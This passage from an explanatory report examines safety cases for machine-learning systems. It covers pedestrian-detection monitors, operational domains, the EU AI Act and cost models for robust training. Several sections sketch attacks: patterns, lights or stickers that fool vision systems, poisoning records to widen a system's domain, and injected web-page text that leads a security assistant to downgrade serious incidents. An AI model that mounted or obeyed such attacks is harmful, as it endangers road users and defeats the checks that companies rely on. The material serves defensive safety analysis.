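Even so, the safety case needed 34 pieces of evidence.

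The researchers chose their data to fit this domain. They generated 616 scenes for each of eight human figures, varying walking speed, direction and distance. The top walking speed was 4 metres per second, or 14.4 km/h, just under the written limit. They also generated 100 scenes with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, for which the car should not brake. They left out conditions outside the ODD, such as heavy snow.

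The driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian but can do almost nothing if it brakes for something harmless, so the researchers added a monitor to prevent false braking. The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. It learned only from SMIRK's training images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, and the monitor rejects any image whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

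A separate team then tested the component on 208,884 images of figures and shapes that the developers had not used. These are the main results, as shares of the images or sequences tested:

| Result | Limit | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians correctly located within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
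| False detections within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The component exceeded the limit on false detections without the monitor, but Borg and colleagues conclude that with the monitor it meets every requirement. However, they first state that two or more misses may occur in at most 1% of sequences, while their test tables use a limit of 3%. Under the 1% limit, the component meets the sequence requirement only without the monitor.

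Within 80 metres, the monitor cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972, about nine more misses for each false detection removed. This trade is defensible if the driver is watching the road, but the Autopilot crashes showed that it isn't safe to assume this.

Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were of a construction worker, the only adult man in these test images. His miss rate rose from 0.08% to 3.8%. Road workers belong to SMIRK's declared domain, but the figures used in training were two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and the monitor was apparently rejecting him because he did not look like them. In an earlier test with two other figures in everyday clothes, the monitor had added only 20 misses.

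This supports the idea that an early domain definition should guide the data. The ODD included road workers, but the researchers kept their road-worker figure for testing, so the monitor was not trained to treat such a person as normal. Holding figures back was sound practice because it revealed the problem. The next version could train on several kinds of road worker and hold out a different one for testing.

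Tests of the whole system revealed less. The researchers reduced 2,430 combinations of conditions to 25 pedestrian scenes that covered every pair of conditions. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, which left about a second to stop. The ODD included a situation that no braking system could handle. Only four of the 25 scenes used the construction worker. If SMIRK rejects him 3.8% of the time, all four tests would still succeed about 85% of the time.

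Borg and colleagues did not test attacks, which were outside the scope of the safety standard they followed, but an attacker might be able to exploit one of their design rules. Once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK keeps treating it as abnormal whatever later images show. The rule keeps false alarms from returning, and it seems reasonable in a domain with only one pedestrian. But someone who makes a pedestrian look strange in the first image SMIRK checks, perhaps with a flash of light or a large placard, could prevent SMIRK from braking for that person at all.

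### When nobody can list the conditions in advance

SMIRK's ODD could be complete because the researchers controlled its environment. On a real road, engineers cannot list everything that may happen. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that experts can often state the range of each parameter, but that the relationships between parameters may be almost impossible to define beforehand. An aircraft's landing speed, for example, depends on weather and visibility. An ODD written early is therefore often incomplete.

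Their answer is to derive the domain from recorded data. Each record of conditions in which the system should work becomes the centre of a bell-shaped curve, with a height of 1 at the record itself and lower values further away. The score of a new situation x combines the heights αᵢ of all the curves at that point:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − αₙ(x)).

If two records give heights of 0.6 and 0.5 and all others give zero, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The situation is inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The makers use held-back records to set this threshold so that, for example, no more than about 10% of future normal situations will fall outside. If they also have examples of conditions that must stay outside, the algorithm narrows the nearest curves until the scores for those conditions are low enough.

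Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two simplified versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domains they already knew. Over 99% of the test situations it accepted were inside the true domain, compared with 79% and 74% of all test situations in the two versions. However, it accepted only 59% and 46% of the situations inside the domain, because the recordings did not cover large parts of it. The method also handled a hole in the domain, wrongly admitting 4.2% of the points in the hole, and 0.55% once it had examples of what to exclude. Drawing the tightest convex boundary around the data admitted 55%.

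A boundary this tight leaves an attacker few conditions outside the declared domain in which the system still acts. But it also rejects many legitimate situations, which helps an attacker who wants to shut the system down. The method draws the boundary around conditions that are common in the data, whether or not they are safe, so dangerous conditions in the recordings stay inside the domain. Christensen and colleagues did not test the effect of mislabeled records. An attacker who could add records might extend the domain to include the conditions they planned to use.

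Deriving the domain afterwards also loses much of the benefit of defining it early, because the data has already been chosen. Christensen and colleagues present their method as a supplement to expert knowledge. A team could write a rough domain first, use it to plan the recordings, and then compare it with the domain derived from those recordings. Recorded conditions that the experts had not mentioned might reveal a forgotten variable, and declared conditions with no recordings would show where to collect more data.

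Wiesbrock responds to the same difficulty by adding probabilities to the written domain. He divides the domain into classes of similar situations and assigns each class its natural frequency. Experts give the overall frequency of each attribute and describe how attributes depend on each other. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination, so the experts don't have to estimate them all. The division should continue until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within a class.

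Suppose that the motorway feature has these classes:

| Class | Share of driving | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 70% | 0.01% |
| Wet day | 15% | 0.05% |
| Dry night | 12% | 0.05% |
| Wet night | 3% | 1% |

The overall failure rate is about 0.05%. An attacker who can choose when to act will choose wet nights, where the rate is 20 times as high. Wiesbrock's classes are still useful against this attacker, though their frequencies are not, because the maker can report the failure rate of the worst class as well as the average. The method protects less well against an attacker who can choose the exact input, because it assumes equal failure rates within a class, and that assumption is only about typical situations.

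Makers can also revise the domain once the system is in use. Narrowing it is fairly quick if the system can enforce the new limit, as when Waymo stopped offering rides near a crowded dead-end street. Widening it requires new data and tests. Either way, attackers can use a newly discovered weakness until the revision takes effect.

Frequent revision also creates problems. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), an earlier paper on SMIRK, describes a planned version that would retrain its network every night to adapt to the individual car. Any test result would then apply only to that day's network. Someone who regularly placed misleading objects along the car's route might also influence what the network learned.

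### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes parts of this approach compulsory for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to sort job applications. Instead of an ODD, the Act refers to a system's "intended purpose", which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Because sales material counts, a provider cannot easily advertise a wider domain than it documents.

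The same article defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. A driver who trusts a car too much would fit this definition. Under Article 9, the provider must assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse and, before selling the system, test it against metrics chosen in advance.

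An early domain definition would also guide decisions covered by several other articles of the Act. The data must suit the geographical, behavioural and functional setting in which people will use the system (Article 10). The instructions must describe foreseeable circumstances that could create risks (Article 13), and human overseers must be able to bring the system to a safe halt (Article 14). The Act does not require the provider to settle all this at the scoping stage, but one who waits until the end may have to collect the data again.

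Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples. The Act doesn't specify how large a change to an input a system must withstand or how accurate it must remain under attack. It requires only measures suited to the circumstances and risks. It is unclear whether a paying customer who manipulates a system counts as an unauthorised third party.

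These duties would barely apply to this report's two main examples. The furniture shop's chatbot would not normally be high-risk, so the main obligation would be to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system. The Act leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle legislation, and legislators must take the high-risk rules into account when they amend it.

As adopted in 2024, the Act set the high-risk rules to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers should check the current consolidated text before relying on either set of dates.

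## Whether a safety case may leave attackers out

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An ODD usually describes weather, light, roads and traffic, so engineers who build a safety case by working through the ODD can cover every condition on the list without considering anyone who wants the system to fail. Some defend leaving attackers out because they consider an attack too unlikely to matter, although attackers, unlike the weather, can respond to what the engineers do.

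### A train and a power grid

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates a method for building safety cases, using a driverless regional train from a German research project as the example. The method is applied to the train's track detector, a neural network that identifies which pixels of a camera image show the track. For each known weakness of AI systems, the method sets goals, and each goal has requirements that reviewers can judge as met or not met.

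The goals for "lack of robustness" are:

- The detector performs well enough under the conditions derived from the ODD, such as sensor noise, bad weather, poor light, dirt on the lens and partly hidden objects.
- A search for conditions that nobody listed has found no unknown weaknesses.
- The team can argue that robustness against attacks is not relevant to the train.

To meet the last goal, the team writes down its reasons, and experts in safety, AI and railways approve them. The safety case would therefore contain measurements of how well the detector works in fog, but only a written argument about attackers. The team's reasons are that the likelihood of an attack with adversarial examples was "negligibly small" according to the train's risk analysis, and that researchers still disagreed about whether testing and hardening a model against such attacks was worthwhile. The team excludes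 both altered pixels and patterns that someone places in the scene.

Tests for natural conditions can miss failures that an attacker could exploit, because they compare average performance with a threshold. Suppose the detector's score, which measures how well its output overlaps with the true track, must average at least 0.90 in fog. A detector that scores 0.91 on 990 foggy images and zero on ten others averages 0.9009 and passes, but an attacker would look for the ten images on which it fails.

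The same research group had reached a similar judgement in the hazard framework described earlier. Schnitzer and colleagues applied it to a neural network that uses voltage and current measurements to detect high-impedance ground faults in power grids. These faults can start wildfires, and even specialists find them hard to identify. The network alerts a person, who decides what to do. The researchers tried out the framework in four hours of interviews with the project's lead data scientist and domain expert. They judged attacks to be extremely unlikely because an attacker would need "extreme effort" to create false data and get it into the system. The framework therefore tests the network against noisy measurements instead.

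Neither example is a finished safety case, and the train team does not claim that its evidence would be sufficient for one. Together, though, they set out the case for leaving attackers out:

1. An attack is very unlikely.
2. An attack would take great effort.
3. Training a model to resist attacks has doubtful value.
4. The safety case therefore needs test evidence only for natural conditions.

### How likely an attack is

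*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) gives the best support for the claim that attacks are unlikely. The researchers looked for attacks on machine learning outside research and found few. In many published examples, the attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal. Someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis, for instance, could edit the medical record instead of calculating a change to the scan. Someone who wants to stop a train could use much cruder methods than designing a pattern for its camera.

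However, Raff and colleagues rate evasion attacks as "realistic" when the attacker has partial or even minimal knowledge of the model, and as impractical only when the attacker needs complete knowledge. They also consider governments, banks and suppliers of models to other companies to be at special risk. They don't list power grids or railways, but a hostile state might well be interested in attacking either.

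An estimate of likelihood can also become outdated. People are more likely to try an attack once they hear that it works, whereas the frequency of fog does not depend on how well a train handles it. A robotaxi company that had counted attacks with traffic cones before July 2023 would probably have found none, and the count would have been useless a month later. Raff and colleagues concede that if a company improves only its ordinary security, an attack on the model will eventually become the easiest way in. They therefore want companies to include robustness in their long-term plans.

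Changes in how people use a technology can create weaknesses too. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, point out that stickers on stop signs were not a vulnerability of machine learning until there were self-driving cars. A team should therefore revisit its estimate while the system is in use. The power-grid framework includes regular checks on whether the incoming data has changed, but it assigns lack of robustness only to the modelling stage, so nothing in it would prompt the developers to reconsider attackers after release.

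It is also unclear how anyone would estimate the likelihood. Khlaaf considers estimating failure probabilities for AI systems an open problem. She distinguishes random hardware failures, which engineers can count, from systematic software failures, which follow from the software's design. A successful adversarial pattern is closer to a systematic failure, since it may work every time someone presents it in the right conditions.

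### How much effort an attack takes

The effort argument is fairly convincing for the power grid. An attacker would need a way to alter the measurements, and someone with that much access could probably do damage in simpler ways.

The person who makes the final decision offers only limited protection. They can reject a false alarm, but if an attack hides a real fault, the network sends no alert and they have nothing to review. The developers describe the network as a decision-support tool "at the project's current state". If a later version could shut down part of the grid by itself, attackers would also have more reason to cause false alarms.

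For a fleet, the cost per target matters more than the cost of the first attack. If developing an attack costs F and each use costs m, the average cost over n targets is F/n + m. If F is $200,000 and m is $50, attacking one vehicle costs $200,050, but attacking 1,000 identical vehicles costs $250 per vehicle. Someone with a reusable attack can also choose to affect many vehicles at once, whereas natural failures tend to occur at different times and places.

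Spring and colleagues point out that every product using a flawed communication protocol or encryption algorithm inherits the flaw, and they suggest that systems inherit flaws in their learning algorithms in the same way. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, has already issued one about a flaw in classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks. Ordinary software flaws usually have a patch, but nobody knows a general fix for this one.

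An attack that works on one system may fail on another that shares the same weakness. Most of the printed patches in the road tests described earlier failed on every commercial car, even though all the cars presumably used neural networks. Reusing an attack is therefore a greater danger among copies of one model than among products from different makers. The power-grid developers expect to retrain their network for each new grid, which would make an attack harder to reuse. The trains in a fleet would more likely share a single track detector.

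An attack also takes less effort when the attacker can buy the product. Raff and colleagues describe how researchers bypassed Cylance, an antivirus program that used machine learning, by studying the product to find which text it associated with harmless files and adding that text to malicious ones. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the only workable defences here, because home users can obtain the program and study it for as long as they like. An attacker can also buy and study a car, but could hardly do so with a regional train.

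### What robust training is worth

For its doubts about hardening models, the train team cites a single paper, from 2017. Raff and colleagues offer a better argument, based on cost. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that come from attackers. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on others. If every error costs the same, the two models break even when

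z = pA.

For example, if the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. This threshold doesn't account for training, which can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing for a robust model. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build one.

The result changes if an error caused by an attacker costs more than an ordinary one. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the difference can be enormous, as when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that will not help to recover it. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard figures given earlier show how much this matters. Switching from the ordinary classifier to the leading robust one loses 1.10 points of accuracy on unaltered images and gains 73.71 on attacked ones. If an error under attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the switch pays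 when

kp / (1 − p) > 1.10 / 73.71 ≈ 0.015.

| Cost of an error under attack, compared with an ordinary error | Share of attacks at which the robust model pays |
|---|---|
| The same | 1 input in 68 |
| 100 times | 1 in 6,700 |
| 1,000 times | 1 in 67,000 |

These numbers are favourable to robust training. They leave out its cost, and most defended models lose far more ordinary accuracy than the leading one. They also come from tiny photographs with small pixel changes, not railway tracks with printed patterns. Still, robust training can be worthwhile when attacks are rare if each successful one does great damage, as one that causes a train accident might.

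The train team also treats testing and hardening as one question, but testing takes much less work. A team that attacks its own detector for a few weeks learns how vulnerable the detector is, even if it then decides not to retrain the model. The train's safety case already requires a search for unlisted weaknesses, and these attacks would fit naturally into that search.

### Protecting the system around the model

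Raff and colleagues would rather reduce the risk by changing the rest of the system. They describe a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to approve invoices. Criminals defeated it with stolen photographs and deepfakes, and obtained $77 million. A more robust face recogniser might have helped, but Raff and colleagues think it would have been better to add a fingerprint check or to issue cryptographic keys in person.

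For evasion attacks in general, they suggest requiring users to register, adding hand-written rules and retraining the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. A railway cannot require registration from everyone who stands beside the line. But the operator has a map of the tracks, so a hand-written rule could compare the detector's output with the map and slow the train when they disagree. Retraining is less suitable for a train, because the operator would have to repeat the safety tests each time.

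They also recommend carefully checking a random sample of the model's predictions, which puts an upper limit on p. By the rule of three, if a sample of 3,000 inputs contains no attacks, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.1% of inputs are attacks. That would be enough to reject robust training if all errors were equally harmful. If an error under attack is 1,000 times as harmful as other errors, the sample would have to contain about 200,000 inputs. The checkers would also have to recognise attacks, and the limit would apply only to the period they sampled.

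Such measures are a serious alternative to robust training, but they don't justify leaving attackers out of the safety case. A team can choose them only after working out who might attack and how, and the safety case would then need evidence that the measures work.

### How the road-vehicle standards divide the work

A further reason for carmakers to leave attackers out of a safety case is that another team may be dealing with them. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers harm caused by inadequate specification or performance rather than by a breakdown. It includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats, which belong to a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. It also excludes "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. A draft quoted by GlobalSpec gives the example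 of a driver who attaches a substitute hand to fool the check for hands on the wheel.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI components. Its published scope does not mention attackers, although Automotive IQ reports that the document also addresses cybersecurity. ISO has marked both it and ISO 21448 for revision.

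| Event | Where it seems to belong |
|---|---|
| Fog hides a stop sign from the camera | ISO 21448 |
| A driver trusts the system too much and looks away | ISO 21448, as foreseeable misuse |
| A driver fits a substitute hand to the wheel | Outside ISO 21448, as feature abuse |
| An intruder alters the car's software | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Someone puts stickers on a stop sign to mislead cars | Unclear |

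The person with the stickers has not broken into anything and is not using the car, so the event doesn't fit well as either an ordinary intrusion or feature abuse. If a child had put the same stickers there for fun, the car's failure to read the sign would be an ordinary performance problem under ISO 21448. The camera would record the same image either way. Choosing the standard by the person's intent therefore separates two failures that may have the same remedy.

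It makes sense to divide the work, because assessing fog requires weather records and a large set of test images, while assessing attackers requires a threat model and people who are good at breaking things. But the stickers could go unassessed if the safety team considers them an attack and the security team considers them a safety problem because the computers are intact. A safety case can reasonably refer to a security assessment instead of repeating it, but the safety team should check that the assessment covers manipulation of what the sensors detect as well as access to the software.

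Adversarial stickers are hard to classify under Khlaaf's distinction between safety and security. Someone in the surroundings acts on the car, which is a security matter, and the car then endangers people around it, which is a safety matter. Khlaaf's version of an ODD covers sensors and input data, so engineers who worked through it would consider attackers as a normal part of the assessment.

### Testing whether an attacker can defeat the system's purpose

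In ordinary penetration testing, hired testers try to gain unauthorised access or control. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes also counting it as a penetration if, under a stated threat model, a tester can make the AI behave in a way that violates one of the system's operational objectives, even without breaking in.

Their example is an assistant that helps a company's security staff sort alerts. Its objective is never to downgrade or close a serious incident without sufficient evidence and a person's confirmation. The attacker has no access to the company's systems but can put text on a web page that the assistant may later read. The testers first confirm that the assistant handles a known incident correctly. They then add text to the page telling automated systems to treat such alerts as false, and repeat the test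 many times because the assistant's answers vary. The attack succeeds if the assistant downgrades the incident often enough, even though no password or server has been compromised.

The proposal also has rules against exaggerated findings. A wrong answer does not count as a penetration if no attacker could realistically have caused it. If an attacker can influence the model but other controls keep the objective safe, the testers report a "behavioral susceptibility" instead. This fits Raff and colleagues' advice, because a system with a weak model can still pass if its other controls work.

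Allahbakhsh and colleagues offer a worked example rather than an experiment, so how well the method works in practice is still unknown. Its results also depend on the threat model. A team that assumes nobody will interfere with the camera's view will find no attacks of that kind, and the researchers warn that finding nothing does not show that a system is secure.

For the train, the objective might be never to continue at full speed when the track ahead is blocked or unclear. The threat model could describe a person beside the line with printed boards and a lamp, but no access to the train or its software. If 300 varied, independent attempts, typical of what such a person would try, all failed, the railway could say with 95% confidence that the success rate was below about 1%. A more inventive attacker might still succeed more often, but the experts who approve the safety case would have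 a test result to examine as well as an argument, and a threat model to update when someone finds a new method.
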